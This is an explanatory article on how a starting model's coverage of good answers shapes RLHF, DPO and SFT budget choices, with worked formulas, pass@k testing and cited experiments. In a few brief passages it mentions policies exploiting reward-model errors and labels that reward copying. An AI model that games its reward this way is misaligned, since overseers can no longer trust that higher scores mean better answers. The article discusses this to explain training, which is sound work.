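# How the quality of the starting model affects reinforcement learning from human feedback

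## What preference training does to a starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person, or another model in their place, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and developers have used some version of it for most well-known assistants since.

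Preference training can only reward answers that already exist, and the model being trained usually writes them. If that model almost never writes a good answer, the judges have few good answers to choose. Results therefore depend heavily on the starting model, the checkpoint (saved state of a model) from which preference training begins.

### The usual sequence

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge, but it continues text where a user would want a reply. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, and the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive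 order and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, answered in two sentences.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of that gap. Developers collect example answers to prompts and train the base model to imitate them, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The fine-tuned model is usually the starting model for preference training, though a base model can also be used.

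Next, the starting model writes two or more answers to each of a new set of prompts, and a judge says which is better. Each comparison consists of a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Developers then train a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the answer's score, instead of a prediction of the next token.

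In the last step, the language model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are answers. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic policy-gradient algorithm, and later ones include REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

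In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, the model that made this sequence standard, using about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Most of the answers came from the SFT models.

Training recipes have grown since. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million comparisons, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. By late 2026, according to Lambert, several developers were training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one. SFT still tends to come first because, Lambert argues, most of the later steps, from collecting comparisons to reinforcement learning, need a model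 with some ability to follow instructions. One exception Lambert mentions is that base models can learn to reason through some mathematics problems from reinforcement learning alone.

### From comparisons to a reward

Turning "this one is better" into a number takes an assumption about how judges choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

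σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards split the judges evenly. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. To fit a reward model, developers write y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, and minimise the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

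The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, about 0.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 higher, and about 3.05 when it scores 3 lower.

This expression depends only on the difference between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. This matters particularly for weak models, because a reward model can learn from the label on two poor answers which one is better, but not how far both fall short of a good answer.

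### The objective and its exact solution

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it would end badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under pure reward maximisation puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. That would hold even for a reward model that captured human preferences perfectly. So RLHF charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the starting model itself. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the objective is to maximise

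E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward of answers that the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over those answers. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that are rare under the reference model. β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explained that the penalty discourages collapse onto a single kind of answer and keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

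The same objective applies when an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct, replaces the learned reward model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the two cases together because only the source of the reward differs.

One can solve this objective exactly. The best policy is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π\* back into the objective. It becomes −β · KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z(x). The second part does not depend on the policy, and the first is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

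After training, the probability of an answer is its old probability times a factor that depends on its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as before training. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

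With the same reward and penalty, two starting models can end up with very different shares of good answers. Suppose every good answer has reward 1, every other answer has reward 0, and β is 0.2. The factor is then e⁵, about 148, for good answers and 1 for the rest. If a model gives good answers 10% of the time before training, their weight becomes 0.1 × 148 = 14.8 against 0.9 for the others, so their share after training is 14.8 / 15.7, or about 94%. If a model starts at 0.1%, the weights are 0.148 and 0.999, and the share of good answers after training is about 13%.

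| Good answers before training | After, with β = 0.2 | After, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |

Training raises the weaker model's share of good answers only to 13% because, beyond that point, the divergence penalty would grow faster than the reward. Raising the share from 0.1% to 94% would require a divergence of about 6.3, which carries a penalty of 1.26 at this β, while the reward would increase by only 0.94. For the stronger model, the penalty for reaching 94% is 0.39.

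The right-hand column shows that halving β fixes the problem in this example, which assumes the reward is exactly right. In practice, reward models make mistakes, and a lower β gives the policy more freedom to exploit them.

The percentages in the table also assume that training reaches the optimum. Real algorithms have to find good answers by sampling, and the weaker model writes a good answer once in a thousand attempts, compared with once in ten for the stronger model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared a small model trained on a known reward with the optimum given by the formula. After two million sampled continuations, the policy was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO and GRPO also work with approximations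 to the objective. The left-hand column of the table shows the probability that a starting model already gives to good answers, which theorists call its coverage.

### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum by a shorter road. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the exact solution and rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the policy:

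r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it drops out when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two of them. That is convenient, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers and nobody can afford to compute it. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

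Here the loss measures every change relative to the reference model. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the log-ratio of their probabilities is zero for both answers, and every comparison has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the reference model, or as the rejected answer becomes less probable. Comparisons that the policy currently orders wrongly get more weight in the update.

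DPO in this form trains on a fixed set of comparisons and never samples from the policy during training. Its derivation assumes that the reference model wrote the answers being compared, so Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that wrote them as the reference when they have it. When they don't, as with a public dataset, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use that instead. DPO therefore keeps an SFT step even though it removes the reward model, and running it directly on a base model causes other problems.

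A weak starting model can harm preference training in three ways. It can make the comparisons less useful, because judges see mostly poor answers. It can make the reward model worse, because the reward model learns from those comparisons and often starts as a copy of the same weak model. It can also limit the optimisation, because there are few good answers to make more likely. DPO has no separate reward model, so only the first and third problems can affect it.

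### How fine-tuning came to go first

Preference training was used on games and simulated robots before it was used on language models, and this early form had no SFT step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. The first clips came from an untrained policy with random weights. People could still compare them, because a robot moving at random sometimes moves the right way, and a viewer can tell which clip shows more of that movement. With 700 human comparisons, the robots came close to what reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, the Atari agents learned a good deal in most games but fell short in several.

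*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports no progress from preferences alone in two harder games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore a long way to score. The researchers reasoned that an agent that explores poorly produces clips so similar that a judge's choice between them conveys very little. They then had the agent imitate human play before collecting preferences, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Q\*bert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without. Most of the labels came from a program that knew the game's score. Imitation made performance worse in Enduro, where the human expert played rather poorly.

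Preference training has no realistic chance of working on a language model that starts out random, because there are too many possible answers. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and one of their tasks called for continuations of 24 tokens, which gives nearly 10¹¹³ possibilities. Even if 10⁵⁰ of them were good, a model that picked tokens at random would need about 10⁶³ attempts to produce one. Until then, a judge would be comparing pairs of gibberish, with no reason to prefer either. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) makes the general point that the space of answers grows exponentially with their length, and that without further assumptions a learner would have to enumerate it. Pretraining removes nearly all of that space from consideration before a judge sees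 any answers.

Ziegler and colleagues began with a pretrained GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on a corpus of books, after which 5,000 comparisons were enough to train it to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or a vivid style. Labellers preferred the result to the model without preference training 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness.

Labellers compared summaries from two preference-trained models, one of which had first been through SFT on human-written summaries. They preferred the model without SFT 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% of the time on news articles.

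That result is weak evidence against SFT, because the winning model mostly copied. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the version with SFT. Copying kept it accurate, so the researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries, compared with 11 of 30 for the version with SFT. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Labellers also preferred the copying model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the labels were not measuring what they had meant by quality.

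A year later, Stiennon and colleagues always started with SFT. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on a filtered set of about 123,000 Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. The fine-tuned model wrote the first summaries for comparison and was the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. They also trained and monitored their labellers much more closely than before. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained with SFT only. Some of the advantage of preference training came from longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

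Ouyang and colleagues applied the same order to a wide range of instructions instead of summaries, starting from GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the base model, so labellers had to write the first prompts. In the final evaluation, plain GPT-3 ranked last. A well-chosen prompt with worked examples improved it, SFT improved it further, and PPO ranked first. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the helpful prompt.

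They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The larger model very probably knew more, but it less often wrote what the person wanted when given an instruction. The comparison was unequal, because only the smaller model had been through SFT and PPO. When Stiennon and colleagues gave the same training to models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, the larger one did clearly better. Size helps, then, provided it improves the answers a model gives to the prompts at hand.

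## Testing whether the model can already produce good answers

Before paying for any comparisons, developers can estimate a starting model's coverage by sampling answers and counting the good ones. Theory gives some guidance on how many samples to draw and what a low count implies for training.

### The coverage coefficient

Theorists often summarise coverage in one number, the coverage coefficient. It is the largest ratio, across all prompts and answers, between an answer's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the starting model:

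C = max π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

Under the exact solution, this ratio equals exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x). In the earlier example with β = 0.2, the numerator is 148 for a good answer. The stronger model starts with 10% good answers, so its Z(x) is 15.7 and its coefficient is about 9. The weaker model starts with 0.1%, so its Z(x) is 1.15 and its coefficient is about 129.

The coefficient C is also the average number of answers that someone who knew the reward would have to draw from the starting model to get one answer distributed as if it came from the optimal policy, without any training. They would keep each drawn answer with a probability proportional to π\*/π₀. The weaker model needs 1,000 draws on average to write one good answer. Its coefficient is lower than that because even its optimal policy seldom gives a good answer. With β = 0.1, the coefficient rises to 957.

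*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the expected number of draws until a best possible answer appears, averaged over prompts. It is 10 for the stronger model and 1,000 for the weaker one. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one such answer, a developer would need 29 draws from the stronger model and 2,995 from the weaker. A single hard prompt can dominate the average. If a model succeeds half the time on each of nine prompts and once in a thousand draws on a tenth prompt, the average is about 102 draws, and the tenth prompt contributes 100 of them.

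### What poor coverage costs

Foster and colleagues study how many reward labels and sampled answers any training method needs, using the number of samples as a proxy for computing time. In their framework, an algorithm receives prompts, obtains answers to them, and can query the reward of any answer it has obtained. It cannot enumerate all possible answers, so it can obtain them only through a sampling oracle, which draws answers from a model. A weak oracle draws only from the starting model, while a strong oracle can draw from any model that training could produce. The algorithm succeeds if its final policy comes close to the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

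Their main result is a lower bound. Unless the algorithm collects labels on a sizeable fraction of all possible answers, the number of samples it needs is, up to constants, at least

min{ C, exp(R_max/β) }

where R_max is the largest possible reward. This holds even with the strong oracle. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer. The starting model gives that answer very little probability, and so does every other available model, except those whose parameters already point almost exactly towards it. An algorithm can search through the parameters, which takes a number of attempts exponential in how many there are. Or it can draw roughly C answers from the starting model and wait for the hidden one to appear.

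When rewards are never negative, the coverage coefficient is at most exp(R_max/β), which is 148 in the running example. A strong KL penalty therefore limits the amount of sampling needed, but only because it keeps the optimum close to the starting model. The bound also describes a worst case. In many real tasks, a partly good answer gives some indication of where better ones lie, which the hidden-answer construction rules out.

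Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model that receives a reward only when its whole answer is correct. The number of rewards it needs grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the starting model's probability of the correct answer. On prompts where the starting model does little better than choosing tokens at random, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Checking each token as the model writes it removes the exponential growth. Foster and colleagues have a related result, based on how probabilities multiply across tokens. If the optimal policy is twice as likely as the starting model to choose the right token at each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole answer.

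Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee success either, so a coverage test is better at ruling out a starting model than at showing that one will work. Huang and colleagues construct a task on which the starting model needs at most six draws, on average, to find the best answer. But plain policy-gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and learning then stalls for a very long time. This happens with exact gradients and with a KL penalty towards the starting model. In their analysis, regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy avoids the problem.

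### Paying in samples or in labels

Human labels usually cost far more than samples, and the number of labels a method needs depends on how it explores. Online DPO fits the policy to the comparisons collected so far, draws two new answers from that policy, has a judge compare them, and repeats. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration, because nothing in the procedure encourages the policy to try unfamiliar answers. An answer that the starting model rarely produces stays rare until it happens to appear in a comparison.

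They prove that even with one prompt and two possible answers, online DPO can have a fixed chance of staying well short of the optimum for ½ · exp( 1/(8β) ) rounds with some starting models. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Each round uses a label, so poor coverage increases the number of labels online DPO needs as well as the number of samples. Foster and colleagues express the number of labels needed with the same formula as their bound on samples, min{ C, exp(R_max/β) }.

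Xie and colleagues propose exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which adds one term to the online DPO loss. The term lowers the probability of answers already drawn from the starting model, which pushes the policy towards unjudged answers that might be better. XPO compares each answer from the policy with one from the starting model, rather than with another from the policy. Its guarantee on the number of labels it needs holds even if the starting model has poor coverage. In a small experiment, XPO matched other DPO variants with significantly fewer comparisons.

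Labels can only inform a method about answers it has hardly ever sampled if those answers have something in common with the ones it has. Foster and colleagues get this from a linear-softmax assumption. Each answer has a fixed list of d numerical features, φ(x, y), and training adjusts only d weights, θ:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β )

They also assume the optimal policy has this form. The difference in reward between two answers is then a weighted sum of the differences in their features, so labels on a moderate number of varied answers are enough to estimate the reward of all the others. Under this assumption, the number of labels XPO needs grows with d² and the accuracy required, but does not depend on the coverage coefficient.

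An algorithm that explores actively can be data-efficient without good coverage, but it still needs good coverage to be computationally efficient. The extra term in the XPO loss makes the loss hard to minimise. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no method that explores only by sampling from linear-softmax policies can both use few labels and run in polynomial time.

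Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, gets around this by sampling heavily from the starting model. It draws many pairs of answers but collects labels only for pairs whose features differ enough from those of pairs already labelled. It then fits a reward model and uses it to filter further samples from the starting model. The number of samples depends on C, unlike the number of labels. The finished policy also takes a lot of computation to run, since each answer can require on the order of C draws from the starting model.

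The linear-softmax assumption roughly describes a network in which training changes only the last layer. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the other layers, and therefore the features, so the guarantee for SpannerSampling does not cover it. Foster and colleagues call the extension to general models perhaps the most important question they leave open, though they consider the lower bounds relevant beyond the linear case. For a developer, the useful lesson is probably that choosing more carefully what to label can save labels but does not remove the need to generate good answers.

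A poor starting model can also make comparison labels less informative. Suppose the model nearly always gives an answer with reward 0, and two rare answers have rewards of 8 and 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rare answers beat the usual one 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so comparisons with the usual answer barely help show which rare answer is better. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that comparing new answers with those of a fixed, poor reference model, as XPO does, can delay learning for a very long time. They propose comparing answers from the two most recent policies instead. Their guarantee for this method covers only a simplified setting with a short list of possible answers and no prompts.

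### Why pretraining loss is a poor guide

Developers already record pretraining loss, but a model with lower loss can have worse coverage. Suppose, as an invented example, that each prompt has one correct answer. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 10% on every prompt. Model B gives it nearly 100% on nine prompts out of ten, and about one in 500 million on the tenth. B has the lower average loss per answer (2.0, against 2.3 for A) and does better on first attempts. With 100 attempts per prompt, though, A finds almost every correct answer, while B still misses one prompt in ten.

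*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) defines a measure that separates the two cases. The coverage profile is the share of answers in the data that a model makes at least N times less probable than they are in the data. For N = 100, it is 0% for model A and 10% for model B. Pretraining loss depends on the average logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, so it can be low even if the model makes a few answers very improbable. *The Coverage Principle* proves that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best. It describes the need for coverage in reinforcement learning as less well understood.

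Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and tracked both the divergence from the data and the coverage profile. The divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile better predicted whether N attempts would include a correct answer. The divergence also grew with the length of the answer, unlike the coverage profile.

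Chen and colleagues prove in their "coverage principle" that next-token prediction improves coverage as a side effect, and that coverage can improve with more data faster than the loss does. So pretraining is a reasonable way to build coverage, even though its loss measures coverage poorly. The coverage profile cannot replace the loss as a measure in practice, because it depends on the true probability of each answer in the data, which nobody knows for real text. The remaining option is to test coverage by sampling answers from the model.

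### Sampling answers and scoring them

The test needs a few hundred prompts like the ones planned for training. The developer samples k answers to each prompt at the temperature that training will use, then records their average quality and the quality of the best one. A sensible k is close to the total number of answers that training will sample for each prompt. For example, a run that visits every prompt ten times and samples eight answers each time has 80 chances to find a good answer, so k should be about 80.

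Where a program can check answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a developer draws n answers to a prompt and c of them are correct, an unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include no correct ones. If 2 of 64 answers are correct, pass@1 is 3%, pass@8 is 24% and pass@32 is 75%. Using 2/64 as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would underestimate pass@32, giving 64%. The developer then averages the pass@k values over prompts.

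A model that gives no correct answers in a sample may still be able to produce them. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts at a prompt, it has a 53% chance of producing no correct answer in 64 attempts. Zero correct answers in 64 attempts rules out only success rates above about 4.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Pooling results from many prompts gives a much tighter estimate of the average success rate, but not of the rate on any one prompt.

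When no program can check the answers, a trusted judge (a person or a strong model) either scores all k of them or picks the best and compares it with an answer the developers would be happy to ship. The result depends on k, so a best-of-16 figure for one model is not comparable with a best-of-64 figure for another.

The average and best scores are most useful together. A low average with a good best answer is the promising case, because preference training can make the rare good answers common. If even the best answers are poor, judges will spend their time ranking bad answers, and the money would probably be better spent on SFT or a stronger starting model. If the average is decent but the best answer is hardly better, judges have little to choose between. The spread of scores among answers to the same prompt, called reward variance, also affects how fast policy-gradient training can progress.

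Average accuracy alone can also be misleading after training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one set of experiments in which reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points while pass@64 fell by about three. Researchers debate whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, partly because of results like this.

### How the test can mislead

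Guessing inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing reaches a pass@8 of 90%. In one example from *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), the correct answers to a set of probability problems took only 30 different values. The base model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts, which is hardly evidence that it could solve the problems. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to produce the right answer. Small values are sensible for comparing models, but they can miss rare solutions that a long training run would find. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes a different measure, Cover@τ, which is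 the share of prompts on which at least a fraction τ of the sampled answers are correct. When τ is high, a prompt with only one correct answer among thousands of samples doesn't count.

A judge can inspect the reasoning as well as the final answer, but its errors then affect the measurement. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested a measure that counts a correct solution only if a language model also approves its reasoning. The researchers inserted errors into the steps and final answers of solutions in three languages. The judges mostly responded to whether the steps agreed with the answer and did not reliably notice errors in the steps. The judge used in the original measure also approved most wrong answers.

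Even a judge that mistakenly approves only 5% of bad answers will approve at least one of 64 bad answers 96% of the time. Similarly, the answer with the highest score is often one that the judge overrated. If 16 answers are equally good and the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the top score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. Scoring the winning answer again from scratch removes this effect, and a second judge may also catch errors that the first one makes consistently.

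The test script can also cause false readings. *What Broke & Why* lists several settings that change a model's score without changing the model. A length limit can cut off a correct solution before it reaches the answer. A lenient program for extracting answers can award points for answers the model did not give. The choice of decoding mode can reverse which of two reasoning models looks better. Developers should use an identical script for all the models they compare.

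Prompt format matters most for base models. A base model that responds to a question with more questions will score close to zero, even if it knows the answer. GPT-3 followed instructions better when its prompt included worked examples, so it makes sense to try a few formats before concluding that a base model rarely produces good answers. If only one format works, the developer should also use it in training, or first teach the model the format intended for training.

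### When the model has every skill but never the whole answer

A poor result does not show what the model lacks. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things before training. The first is full-solution support, which is how readily the model produces complete, correct solutions within a feasible number of samples; pass@k is one estimate of it. The second is atomic primitive coverage, which is how reliably the model performs each skill a solution needs when the prompt names the operation and supplies the intermediate result. Qu scores this coverage by the success rate on the weakest required skill.

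The two measures define three regimes:

- **Amplification:** the model has the skills and sometimes produces whole solutions, so reinforcement learning can make those solutions more common.
- **Composition-limited:** the model has the skills but rarely or never puts them together. It may need worked examples of complete solutions, easier problems first, or rewards for intermediate steps.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks some of the skills too, and probably needs SFT or mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data.

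If a model produces complete solutions but seems to lack the skills they require, Qu suspects that the measurements are misleading. The model may be solving the problem in a different way or may have memorised the answers.

Qu tested the framework on an artificial task with five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models on F alone or on both operations separately, then gave some of them 100 or 300 mixed examples. Qu then trained every checkpoint the same way with GRPO, rewarding only solutions that were correct at every step, and measured success on 150 held-out problems with 64 samples for each.

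The table shows the checkpoints that had learned the operations F and G separately. All of them performed each operation almost perfectly when asked for it alone.

| Model | Mixed examples | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 6% | 18% | 45% |
| | 300 | 75% | 89% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| | 100 | 55% | 63% | 98% |
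| | 300 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 5% | 7% | 31% |
| | 300 | 19% | 53% | 87% |

The two Qwen models had mastered both operations, but without mixed examples they never produced a complete solution. They therefore never received a reward and learned nothing from GRPO. A hundred mixed examples were enough for them to start learning.

Gemma looks like an exception because it improved from a measured pass@64 of zero. But Qu checked the training logs and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, a test on 150 prompts would find no solved prompt about 64% of the time. The held-out test was too small to reliably detect solutions this rare, and it used different prompts from training. This is a good reason to include some training prompts in a coverage test, and many of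 them if the first results are close to zero.

The tests of separate skills also had problems. Some checkpoints learned F alone and then saw 300 mixed examples. They still scored 0% or 1% on G by itself, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and GRPO raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not establish that testing separate skills improves predictions beyond using full-solution support alone. For now, it seems best to test whole answers first and to test separate skills only when the model produces no correct whole answers. In that case, another check is to supply the first few steps of a correct solution and see how often the model finishes it. If a short start helps a lot, the model probably has trouble putting the steps together.

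### From checkable answers to preferences

Qu's experiments and the pass@k results all use verifiable rewards, and the tasks are mostly mathematics or artificial puzzles. Preference training has an advantage for weak models because a judge can say which of two failures is better, whereas a program that checks for a fully correct answer gives every failure the same zero. The two Qwen models that learned nothing from GRPO might have learned something from a judge who preferred solutions with more correct steps. Nobody has shown this for Qu's task, but the simulated robots that started with random movements did learn from a judge's comparisons. Many preference tasks, such as writing a polite email, also have a wide range of acceptable answers, so coverage is often less of an obstacle than in mathematics.

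The theory carries over fairly directly to learning from comparisons. Xie and colleagues already proved their result on passive exploration for comparisons. Foster and colleagues used numerical rewards, but SpannerSampling needs only a small change to work with Bradley–Terry comparisons, though it then needs more labels by a factor of about exp(R_max), where R_max is the largest reward. This factor is 2.7 when R_max is 1 and 148 when it is 5. Foster and colleagues' lower bound on samples should also hold. An algorithm given exact rewards could generate Bradley–Terry comparisons from them, so receiving only the comparisons cannot make its task easier.

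Preference training can also hide poor coverage. When the reward is verifiable, a model that never solves the task gets no reward, and developers notice within a few steps. But a preference comparison always has a winner, even if both answers are bad, so the policy's average score can rise without any answer becoming good. Before collecting comparisons, developers should therefore judge the best of k answers against a fixed standard, such as a competent person's answer, as well as against the model's other answers.

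## How much supervised fine-tuning to do first

A base model that scores badly on a coverage test often has the knowledge to answer but rarely writes the kind of answer people want. The usual remedy is SFT on example answers, called demonstrations. Demonstrations and comparisons usually come out of the same budget, so a developer has to decide how many of each to buy. In most experiments so far, the first thousand or so demonstrations helped a lot, and after that the money was usually better spent on comparisons.

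### What SFT changes

SFT raises the probability of each token in the demonstrated answers. Every example therefore reinforces what the demonstrations have in common: they respond to the instruction instead of continuing it, follow a certain layout, and finish with an end-of-answer token. A particular fact or solution method may appear in only a few examples, so the model learns it much more slowly.

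*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) gives an example from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In a math problem, one pair of heels costs $33, another costs twice as much, and a pair of boots costs $5 more than both pairs together, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200 and showed no working. After SFT on 1,000 worked solutions, the model set out numbered steps in the right layout and found that the heels cost $99, but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After further training on 9,000 comparisons, it used the same layout and got $104.

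That is a single hand-picked problem, but Raghavendra draws the same general conclusion from more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs in *Disentangling Post training performance from data*. A little SFT teaches a model to reason in steps, even if the steps are not always right. Preference training can then use its weaker signal to improve accuracy instead of style. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka similarly describes preference training as adjusting how a model chooses among answers it can already produce, and adds that SFT doesn't mathematically have to come first.

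More SFT can also improve accuracy. Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores kept rising with the number of demonstrations at every model size they tried. But each further gain takes many more examples.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs to find the best split. They used base models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and trained each model on one task at a time:

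- **Summarisation** of Reddit posts, where GPT-4o judged whether the model's summary beat a reference summary.
- **Helpfulness** in answering users' questions, which GPT-4o judged in the same way.
- **Instruction following**, which they measured with IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check.
- **Grade-school mathematics**, which they measured with GSM8K, a set of word problems with numerical answers.

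Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples per task. Of these, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% were demonstrations for SFT, and the rest were comparisons for DPO. For instance, with a budget of 10,000 examples and an SFT share of 25%, a model trained first on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 comparisons.

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. As the total grew, the best split included a growing share of comparisons. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with 75% used for SFT. The larger set had more of both kinds of data (15,000 demonstrations against 1,250, and 5,000 comparisons against 3,750), so most of the extra demonstrations apparently added nothing. The pattern was similar with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from individual answers labelled good or bad.

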